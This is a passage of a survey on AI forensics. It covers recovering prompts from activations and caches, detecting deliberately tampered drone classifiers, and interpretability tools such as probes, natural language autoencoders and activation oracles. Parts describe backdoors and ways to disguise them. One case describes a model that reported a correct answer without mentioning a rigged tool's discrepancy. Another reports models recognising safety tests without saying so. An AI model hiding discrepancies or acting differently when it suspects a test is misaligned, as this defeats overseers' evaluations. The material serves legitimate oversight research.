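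Outsiders without access to the weights can still test which model a service is running now. *One Token Is Enough* asks the service many times for a random number between 1 and 100, because the distribution of answers differs between models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning summaries that hosted services show to users. These tests help with a past incident mainly if somebody also ran them at the time.

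### Recovering a lost prompt from activations

Replaying a decision requires its input, which is sometimes missing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a language model's activations normally identify the prompt exactly.

Their theorem covers models of the standard design, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite, and the model's functions must be smooth in a technical sense (real-analytic). Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and run for a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts s and s′ give different activations at the last token:

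s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here θ stands for the trained weights and r for the last token's activations in the final layer.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights where the two prompts' activations differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in the thin set, and the paper shows that gradient descent doesn't move them into it. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them together.

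This doesn't apply to the toy network in the first section, which produced the same activations for two different images. That network used ReLU, which isn't smooth, and its inputs could be any brightness. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related point that language models are invertible only over inputs made of real tokens, not over arbitrary numerical inputs.

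The theorem's proof also leaves out common training steps, such as clipping large updates and training in low precision, as von Strauss (2025) notes in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. Still, Nikolaou and colleagues made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no two with the same activations. They also found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits. When von Strauss rounded the activations instead, no prompts shared the same activations at 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. An investigator should therefore be more cautious about a compressed record of activations than about a compressed model.

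Somebody could also create collisions on purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other leaves the activations unchanged. Two embeddings are very unlikely to match by accident, but someone who builds a model to be hard to investigate controls the weights and could make them match.

Knowing that only one prompt fits doesn't provide a way to find it. The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs more than the theorem does: the activations at every token position in one layer, along with the weights. It works from left to right:

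1. Run the model on single tokens from the vocabulary until one gives the activations recorded at position 1. That is the first token.
2. Keep that token, try candidates after it, and look for a match with position 2.
3. Repeat to the end of the prompt.

For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, testing one token at a time takes at most 100 × 50,000, or 5 million, trials. Testing whole prompts would mean searching 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possibilities. SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On two larger models it tried about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token, and at that rate the 100-token prompt would need roughly 10,000 trials.

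On GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These prompts are far shorter than an agent's context window, which can hold many thousands of tokens.

SIPIT still works on rounded activations if the error in each one is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. An investigator would need to measure that error on the actual hardware, because it can be large. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that splitting one calculation into two parts shifted a small model's token scores by up to 1.25.

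### Recovery from caches and probabilities

Full activations rarely survive, but the key-value cache sometimes does, and it has an entry for every token in every layer. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studied the cache as a privacy risk and tried three ways of recovering prompts from it, using 1,000 real conversations and models of up to 8 billion weights.

One way to recover the input is to undo the multiplication that produced the cache. This generally works only on the first layer of older designs, because most newer models compress the cache in a way that has no unique inverse. Another way is to guess the input token by token, as SIPIT does, and keep the candidate whose cache entry is closest to the recorded one. This needs only one layer. Luo and colleagues improved this second method by first running known text through the model to learn how close a true match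 should be. The table shows the improved version's scores on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect copy.

| Model that produced the cache | Weights the investigator holds | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| A further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B | The original | 0.868 | 0.122 | 0.479 |
| Llama 2 7B | The older LLaMA 7B | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

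Luo and colleagues' description of the method as highly effective against the further-trained model is fair for the first layer but not for the middle layer, where the method was close to useless. The method fails completely with the wrong model's weights, so prompt recovery, like replay, depends on knowing the model version.

The remaining method loads the whole cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". It is quick, but it needs every layer, and the overlap averaged only 0.42. Like the answers from a rehosted phone chat, the result may also contain invented text. Token-by-token matching is better evidence because anyone with the weights and the cache can recompute each match.

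A missing layer in the cache does little harm, but missing early tokens make the input harder to recover because each guess builds on the text before it. Later cache entries may still contain traces of the missing text. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) found that a model reading a cached passage sometimes produced a family name that had appeared only before the passage. Such traces could give an investigator a lead, but not a reliable copy of the missing text.

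Some services log the probabilities of candidate tokens. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from next-token probabilities, and Nazir and colleagues (2025) recovered more prompts exactly by using probabilities from several steps. Once the second model is trained, these methods don't need the original model's weights, but the training takes a lot of computation and the reconstructed prompt isn't guaranteed to be right. An investigator who can query the original model could check a proposed prompt by running it and comparing the resulting probabilities with the logged ones.

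If only the final text survives, recovering the exact prompt is generally impossible. Many prompts lead to the answer "Yes", and that single token retains almost none of the information in the activations that distinguished them. Methods that guess a prompt from its output can suggest the subject and perhaps the kind of instruction, but an investigator shouldn't present the guess as the actual prompt.

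### What a successful replay proves

A successful replay proves that the model could produce the recorded output from the recorded input. If the original run used random sampling, one match in many attempts shows only that the output was possible, and the investigator should report how many attempts it took. A long exact match using the original seed is much stronger evidence, and with attestation it gives good reason to believe that this model did produce the output.

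An exact replay doesn't prove why the model made a decision, because it restores the whole situation at once, including the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the conversation and the effects of training on the weights. If the provider in the financial case replayed the unauthorised transaction perfectly, it would get the same result whether the cause was a planted instruction or poisoned training data. Separating the two requires changing one element at a time and running the model repeatedly from the same point. An exact replay makes that experiment possible by giving the investigator a starting point known to lead to the harmful act.

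## Finding what an image classifier was trained to recognise

Replaying a decision requires a record of the input, which a drone that has just hit someone may not have kept. An investigator who has the drone can still show its vision system new images and see how the activations change. Schneider and Breitinger tested this approach in three experiments on image classifiers, networks that assign each image to one of a fixed number of classes. They trained some networks to recognise something an attacker would care about and others only to do a legitimate task, then checked whether the activations differed between the two groups.

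The networks were convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. Lower-layer filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, while upper-layer filters respond to more specific things, such as digits on a shirt. Each filter produces one activation for every position in the image. Schneider and Breitinger call each of these activations a feature.

### What the investigator can read

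The investigator has grey-box access in Schneider and Breitinger's sense. For each image, the investigator gets a list of activations from three neighbouring layers, but no gradients. The order of the list is scrambled but is the same for every image. Because the network computes its layers in sequence, the investigator can tell lower layers from upper ones, but can find out what activates a particular neuron only by trying images.

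In the first experiment, the investigator has even less information. They can't see the classifier's answers and don't know what its classes are or how many it has. The attacker may also have added disguise layers, which do irrelevant calculations after the real ones, so the last values computed may not be the output. The investigator does have unlabelled images like those the drone saw. To get these, Schneider and Breitinger suggest asking the players to re-enact the incident, or filming the next match between the same teams.

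### The filming drone

In this scenario, a drone films football matches from the sideline and keeps the referee in the centre of the picture. The malicious version also recognises one player by her shirt number and drops on her when she comes near the sideline, to make it look like an accident. An ordinary object detector finds the people in each frame, and a custom network that the attacker trained then classifies them one at a time.

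The investigation has four steps:

1. **Isolate each person.** A frame produces one list of activations per detected person, but nothing shows which list belongs to whom. The investigator erases one person from the frame, fills the gap with background and runs the frame again. The list that disappears belonged to that person. If none disappears, the drone had not detected them.
2. **Group the features.** A layer with 256 filters and 64 positions has 16,384 features, and many are near-duplicates because neighbouring positions see almost the same thing. The investigator records how every feature responds to every image, then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the features into 500 groups that respond alike. The feature nearest the centre of each group represents it.
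3. **List the top images.** For each representative, the investigator lists the six images that activated it most.
4. **Inspect them by eye.** If all six show the same shirt number, the network has probably learned to respond to that number.

Coincidences can mislead the investigator in the last step. In Schneider and Breitinger's example, a feature responds to the colour orange, but its top three images might all happen to show the same player. Listing more images makes this less likely but takes longer. Using fewer groups saves time but increases the risk of clearing a malicious network. At five seconds per group, 500 groups take about 42 minutes, and the investigator has to repeat the work at several depths because the network may contain disguise layers.

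To score the results, Schneider and Breitinger define feature consistency as

F = 100 × |S| / |T|

where T is the set of top images for a representative and S is the subset showing the suspicious concept. If four of the six top images show the number 10, the feature consistency is 100 × 4/6, or about 67 per cent.

The experiment used 2,013 cut-out figures from a 35-minute video of a real match. The networks were trained on 60 per cent of them, and the investigator received the rest without labels. Each of five shirt numbers was used as the target in turn. The table gives the scores and standard deviations for two versions of the drone's legitimate task.

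| Legitimate task | Layers | Untampered network | Malicious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the referee from everyone else | Top | 0.0 | 5.0 ± 1.8 |
| | Upper | 0.0 | 3.0 ± 0.7 |
| | Lower | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Also tell other shirt numbers apart | Top | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| | Upper | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| | Lower | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

Schneider and Breitinger describe these figures as average feature consistencies, but they are probably the percentage of groups in which every top image showed the target's number. They write in the text that a few per cent of features had full consistency. A true average would also almost never be exactly zero, since the target would appear among some groups' top images by chance. If so, a score of 5.0 means that about 25 of the 500 groups met this condition.

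The target player appeared in the untampered referee-tracker's training data, but the network had no features for her number because tracking the referee did not require reading numbers. Schneider and Breitinger point out that shirt numbers could have helped it distinguish players from the referee, so this outcome was not guaranteed. The lower layers revealed nothing in either network, as expected, because they respond to patterns common to many classes.

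### Why a suspicious feature needs a reference model

When the legitimate task includes reading other shirt numbers, the untampered network also has groups in which every image shows the target's number. A network that has to recognise 11 and 20 needs features for the shapes of digits, and some of these will respond to the target's 10. If the scores are percentages of groups, the untampered networks had about two such groups on average in the top layers and the malicious ones had six or seven. An investigator who found three such groups in a seized drone's network, with no other evidence, couldn't tell whether the network was malicious.

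A suspicious feature is therefore evidence of tampering only to the extent that an honest network doing the same job would lack it. This also applies to the easy version of the task, where Schneider and Breitinger say that an investigator who finds a suspicious group can be confident that someone specifically trained the network to detect the target. They can say this because they had trained honest referee-trackers and knew that these scored zero. In a real case, an investigator would rely on witnesses to learn what the drone was supposed to do. If the manufacturer had added a function for following star players, features for the number 10 would not be evidence of tampering.

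A reference model doesn't settle every case. On the harder task, the average difference between honest and malicious networks was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but a network with a top-layer score of 0.75 would be within one standard deviation of both averages. Schneider and Breitinger don't give an error rate for judging a single network, which is what an investigator has to do.

It may also be hard to get a reference model. One from an identical drone supplied by the manufacturer would work, provided that the manufacturer isn't a suspect. Otherwise, Schneider and Breitinger suggest that investigators label their own footage, train an honest and a malicious network on it, and compare both with the suspect network. These networks could differ from the suspect network for reasons unrelated to tampering, such as the length of training, so the investigator should probably train several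 of each.

A contest on a related problem also supports using a reference. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how five teams tried to find four secret triggers in a classifier with 1,000 classes. One trigger was a spoon anywhere in the picture, which often made the network classify the picture as a lawn mower. Two teams found all four triggers, and both compared the tampered network with a clean one. One of them measured how strongly thousands of everyday concepts pushed each network towards a class, then looked for concepts that affected only the tampered network. This removes the ordinary associations that any such network learns, like the one between forks and food. The comparison helped but may not be essential, since two other teams found three of the four triggers, apparently without it. All the teams could use gradients, so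 the contest did not test the grey-box method.

### The parcel drone

In the second experiment, the delivery drone should release its parcel over a landing pad, but an attacker has retrained it to release the parcel when it detects a particular person. The investigator can see which class the network chooses and has a public, labelled set of images similar to those used to train a drone that has not been tampered with.

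Schneider and Breitinger consider two ways of tampering. In replacement tampering, the attacker swaps the training images of landing pads for images of the person. In enhancement tampering, the attacker keeps the landing pads and adds the person to the same class, so the drone still does its job. They simulated both with CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with one randomly chosen class standing in for the landing pad and another for the person. They trained 30 networks of each kind, and only about 1 per cent of the training data differed between kinds.

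The first test is to show the network public images of landing pads and count how often it fails to recognise them.

| Network | Error over all classes | Error on landing pads | Failure to release the parcel on images like the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Replacement tampering | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Enhancement tampering | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Tampering can't be detected from the overall error, but replacement tampering is obvious from the error on landing pads. A drone tampered with in this way would also stop making deliveries, so its owner might well notice before an investigator did. The test misses enhancement tampering, because an error of 0.42 is well within the normal variation between classes.

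The last column suggests that an investigator could easily catch enhancement tampering by showing the drone pictures of the intended victim. The investigator would need to know who the victim was and have the right pictures. Schneider and Breitinger imagine a drone that acts only when the victim is alone, while all the investigator's pictures show her with other people. The drone would not respond to those pictures, but some of its features still might.

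Their second test is meant for this situation. The investigator has three sets of unlabelled images. One resembles the legitimate target, another resembles the attacker's target and the third is unrelated to either, but the investigator doesn't know which is which. In the experiment, the resemblance was loose. For example, if the attacker had used photographs of men, the investigator might have had photographs of women. None of the networks had been trained on any of the investigator's three classes.

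The investigator first removes the unrelated set by having the network classify every image in each set, then ranking the classes by how many images each received. The release class had a median rank of 2 for images like the legitimate target, 4 for images like the attacker's and 12 for unrelated images. Random guessing would put it at around 48. Even unrelated images were often assigned to the release class because it covered two different subjects and had more training images than the others. The standard deviations were about 7 to 17, so the rank from a single set is weak evidence.

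Next, the investigator lists the features that are active for public images of landing pads and checks how many are also active for each remaining set. A feature counts as active for a set if its average activation on that set is more than one standard deviation above its average over all images. Both remaining sets tend to trigger the release, but only the one that resembles landing pads should share the landing pads' features. The other set must trigger the release for some other reason, which makes it the suspicious one.

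The published results contradict this reasoning. In both the paper's table and its text, the attacker's set shared an average of 2.14 features with the landing pads and the legitimate set only 0.10. Schneider and Breitinger chose the legitimate set because it resembles the landing pads, so the labels are probably swapped. If they are, an investigator who relied on the published labels would suspect the wrong set of images.

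Even with the labels swapped, the test is fragile. It relies on an average of about two shared features, and the paper doesn't report how much this varied between networks. The paper also gives no figure for the unrelated set, but images that have nothing to do with landing pads should share few features with them too. The feature comparison therefore probably can't distinguish the attacker's images from irrelevant ones, and the method works only if the noisy ranking step has already removed the irrelevant images.

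### Testing for a missing class

The third experiment leaves out the drone scenario and tests two general questions: whether the network was trained to recognise a given set of images as a class, and whether the investigator's collection covers every class the network was trained to recognise.

For the first question, let Mⱼ(D) be the average activation of feature j over a set of images D, and let D_all be all the investigator's images together. Feature j is characteristic of D if

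Mⱼ(D) > Mⱼ(D_all) + 1.5 × sd(Mⱼ(D_all))

where sd is the standard deviation of the feature over all the images. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 over all images, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold is 0.65, so if the feature averages 0.9 on pictures of trucks, it is characteristic of trucks. The investigator counts the characteristic features N(D) for each set, and concludes that the network was not trained on D if

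N(D) + 1.5 × sd(N) < average N

Schneider and Breitinger tried this on two network designs, VGG-11 and ResNet-10, and two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 (photographs) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They left out each class in turn and trained three networks of each design without it. They counted a result as correct only if the test flagged the missing class and none of the other nine.

The second question needs a different test, because the investigator can't show the network images of a class that nobody has thought of. Schneider and Breitinger look for silent features, whose average activation is below a threshold for every set in the collection. Such features may respond to something the collection lacks. They judge the collection incomplete if more than three features are silent. They tried two thresholds. The table gives the share of correct results for both questions.

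| Network and images | Class left out of training | Class missing from the collection, threshold 0.025 | Class missing from the collection, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-10, Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11, Fashion-MNIST | 0.7 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The test for a class left out of training did well in an experiment that favoured it. Suppose that nine of an investigator's sets have 50 characteristic features each and the tenth has 4. The average is 45.4 and the standard deviation 13.8, so the test flags the tenth set, because 4 is more than 1.5 standard deviations (20.7) below the average. If four of the ten sets have only 4 features each, the average falls to 31.6 and the standard deviation rises to 22.5. The test then flags none of them, because 4 is less than 1.5 standard deviations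 (33.8) below the average. An investigator's images of bystanders, vehicles and buildings could easily include many things that the network never learned. The investigator can avoid this problem by computing the average and standard deviation only from sets that the network is known to have learned, but that requires some knowledge of its training.

The test for a missing class depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.025 to 0.05 improved the result for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 from 0.13 to 0.92, but lowered it for ResNet-10 on Fashion-MNIST from 0.87 to 0.33. Schneider and Breitinger chose thresholds by looking at plots. They suggest that an investigator leave one set out of the collection and see which features are then least active. If most of these respond to the omitted set, the collection was probably complete. If fewer than half do, other features probably respond to something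 that the investigator hasn't shown the network.

These results also come from a single layer of 512 neurons, which is better access than the jumbled three-layer list. Schneider and Breitinger found that when three layers were mixed together, the first test still worked well but the second became much noisier.

### How far the results reach

All these networks were small, even for 2023. The filters in the filming drone's custom network have about 434,000 weights in total, and the photographs in the other experiments were tiny. Schneider and Breitinger call the classifiers fairly inaccurate. They give a test accuracy of about 45 per cent for the parcel drone, although an error of 0.44 would mean 56 per cent. They expect the methods to work better on more accurate networks, where there is less noise. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on a large network, which would also have many more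 features to inspect.

They also did not test whether people can do the inspection. They calculated feature consistency from the labels, so nobody had to recognise the number 10 in a row of blurry figures. Some evidence suggests that people can use top images in this way. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) found that people predict a feature's response better from real images than from artificial ones designed to excite it. Even with the artificial images, they were right 82 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. But *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) treats it as an open question how well the strongest responses characterise a neuron. A neuron may respond to several concepts, and the top six images might show only one of them.

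Artificial images can also mislead a forensic investigator. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks for which such images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network processes ordinary pictures. Generating artificial images also usually requires gradients, which gives a grey-box investigator a second reason to use real images.

Real images, however, can't reveal a trigger that they don't contain. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about every method that relies on a fixed set of images. In the filming-drone experiment, the investigator's images came from the same match as the attacker's training images, with the same players in the same light. Images from a re-enactment would resemble the training images less closely. Schneider and Breitinger acknowledge that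 such images may differ from the incident in subtle ways that matter, and they expect collecting them to take more effort than the analysis.

An attacker who expects an investigation can make it harder. Besides disguise layers and enhancement tampering, Schneider and Breitinger mention planting the behaviour only weakly and keeping the whole classifier inaccurate, so that differences are hard to tell from noise. Planting the behaviour weakly leaves fainter traces, but the behaviour may then fail when the attacker wants it to work. They measured the effect on detection only for enhancement tampering.

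The attacker might also change the drone's control software or hardware instead of the classifier. Even a sound finding about the classifier shows only what the drone can recognise. In the first experiment, the instruction to drop on the player is in the control logic, which Schneider and Breitinger did not examine. An investigator who finds features for the player's shirt number still has to show that the drone used them to attack her.

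### What later work has added

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or an application of the methods to a seized device. Dehghantanha and Homayoun credit Schneider and Breitinger with framing the question of whether an AI system caused an event. But they list reading activations as a white-box technique and say investigators should treat the results as indicators, not automatic proof of cause. This caution seems right for all three experiments, which show that a network responds to something but not that the response caused the incident.

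Other researchers have improved parts of the procedure for purposes other than forensics. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that searches for neurons matching a written description, based on the images that activate them most. It could replace much of the inspection by eye. For comparison with a reference model, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents a method for finding visual concepts that one network has learned and another has not. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) describes a related method that filters out what two models have in common, needs no training, and recovered known differences in tests. It might suit grey-box access because it works on any model that produces a list of numbers for each image. However, its tests did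 not involve jumbled layers or an attacker trying to hide.

Scamardo's master's thesis *AI Forensics* (2025/26) examined a face-recognition network, using its normal behaviour as the reference. It reports that a backdoor planted during training was detectable from changes in the network's internal representation of faces. The task differs from the drone experiments but relies on the same kind of comparison. Newer funding is going to work on text-based systems. The University of Twente's *INSIDE* project (2025), which has German government funding and runs until September 2030, deals with the forensics of these systems and describes their manipulation as difficult to prove conclusively.

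## Translating a language model's activations into statements

A language model's activation at one token is a list of thousands of numbers that can encode the topic, the tone and a plan for the next sentence at once. Several tools translate such a list into a statement, for example that the model represented its situation as a test. The statement may suggest why the model acted as it did, but it can be wrong even when it reads fluently.

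### Linear probes

A linear probe, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines as a freshly fitted linear decoder, answers one question that the investigator chooses beforehand. Suppose the question is whether the financial assistant represented a retrieved document as an instruction from its operator. The investigator collects texts for which the answer is known, some yes and some no, runs the model on them, and records the activation h at the same layer each time. A standard fitting procedure, logistic regression, then finds a list of coefficients c and a constant b so that

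p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·h + b))

is close to 1 for the "yes" texts and close to 0 for the others. Here c·h means multiplying each number in the activation by its coefficient and adding up the results. If an activation had only two numbers, (1.2, 0.4), and the probe had coefficients (2, −1) and constant −0.5, the sum would be 1.5 and p about 0.82.

The investigator should test the probe on texts that were not used to fit it, preferably texts of a different kind, because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. If all the operator's instructions in that data were formal and all the other documents were chatty, the probe may have learned to detect formality.

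Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the model used it. A model reading a bank statement probably encodes the currency and the month, whether or not they affect its decision to make a payment. The investigator chose the probe's coefficients, and the model's later layers don't have to compute the same weighted sum.

To show that a model uses a concept, the investigator has to change the concept inside the model and see whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a case in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a probe's score, but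 the investigator must be able to alter activations during a run as well as read them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A probe is little help to an investigator who doesn't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under examination. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. It works as follows:

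1. The original model reads a text, and the software records its activation h at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it, and the software inserts h, suitably scaled, at the placeholder. The verbaliser then writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one where h came from, reads z. A learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z).

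Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E means the average over many activations and descriptions, with every activation scaled to length 1.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries.

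Reinforcement learning came next. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions and activations. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser's style drifts from that of the summaries. The penalty and the summaries keep the text readable, because the reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to be readable or true.

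The main measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average misses by 0.50 and the reconstruction by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

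FVE compares only numbers, so the researchers also tested the descriptions themselves. On five tasks with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though in one case accuracy rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French to check whether the two copies had developed a hidden code. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. The quality of the writing declined, and a substantial share of the descriptions' claims about the input text were false throughout training.

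In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the description of its activations included a prediction of a joke or rhyme about a rabbit and possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". The model's second line did end in "rabbit". The description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

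To test the part of the description about the rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation carried a plan for the rhyme, but it doesn't support the part of the description about the white jacket.

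In another case, closer to an incident investigation, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on it. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. In a separate analysis that traced influence between features, the earlier answer also had more influence than the tool's result.

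### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, but the prediction may fail if the model recognises the test. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions during coding, and under 1 per cent on real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

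Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had another model grade the 50 descriptions for test awareness. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one description was graded that way. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. Ten of the 16 evaluations had more than 5 per cent of their transcripts counted as test-aware, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

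The any-of-50 rule makes the percentages hard to interpret. If one description in 100 were a false alarm, independently of the rest, about 40 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. False alarms must be much rarer than that in ordinary conversations, because so few of those transcripts counted as aware, but programming tasks could produce more. Anthropic's internal coding sessions are a fairer comparison for SWE-bench. Two of 50 transcripts counted as aware there, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 13 per cent, still well below the 26 per cent for SWE-bench.

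The rule can also miss awareness. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions showed, apparently because they covered a sample of only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

They made two such comparisons. Pushing the model's activations towards a direction associated with testing raised the measure, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but object to calling it a belief. A state that encoded artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. The objection is especially strong for SWE-bench, because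 some of the descriptions named its task format, and a model can recognise a famous format without drawing any conclusion from it.

Some evidence suggests that the recognition can affect behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which scores single tokens by how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce them. In some evaluations, "fake" and "fictional" scored highly, and removing those representations could lead the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

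### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that answers an investigator's questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by further training a single copy of the model under examination. Its prompt contains a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the oracle's own activation g at each placeholder to

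g′ = g + ‖g‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation under examination. The formula scales v to the same length as g, so activations of any size fit.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle must produce the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-weight model and 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-weight model. By comparison, the reinforcement learning for one NLA on a 27-billion-weight model took 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs).

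An oracle is convenient for an investigator with a specific suspicion, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to a Russian-speaking user, though nobody had asked about one, and this led the researchers to faulty training data. An oracle asked about a Russian-speaking user might have guessed yes. When the researchers trained their own oracles, rewording a question moved scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. To reduce a similar bias, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed and averages the results.

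*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Its answer then adds nothing to a transcript the investigator already has. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further-trained oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a negative answer is weak evidence too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

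### The template lens

The template lens doesn't write anything. It scores how closely an activation resembles the model's average activation just before a given word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead naturally up to the word but stop before it. The model under examination reads them, and the average of its activations at the final position is μ_w. The template for the word is

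t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average over all words, so subtracting it removes what the passages have in common. Σ records how activations normally vary, and multiplying by its inverse stops the most variable directions from dominating the score. The term λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. The word's score for an activation h is then t_w·h.

In a transcript about blackmail, the template lens returned "blackmail", while the Jacobian lens returned only the fragment "black" because it works on single tokens. Templates can also be used to alter a model's activations. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

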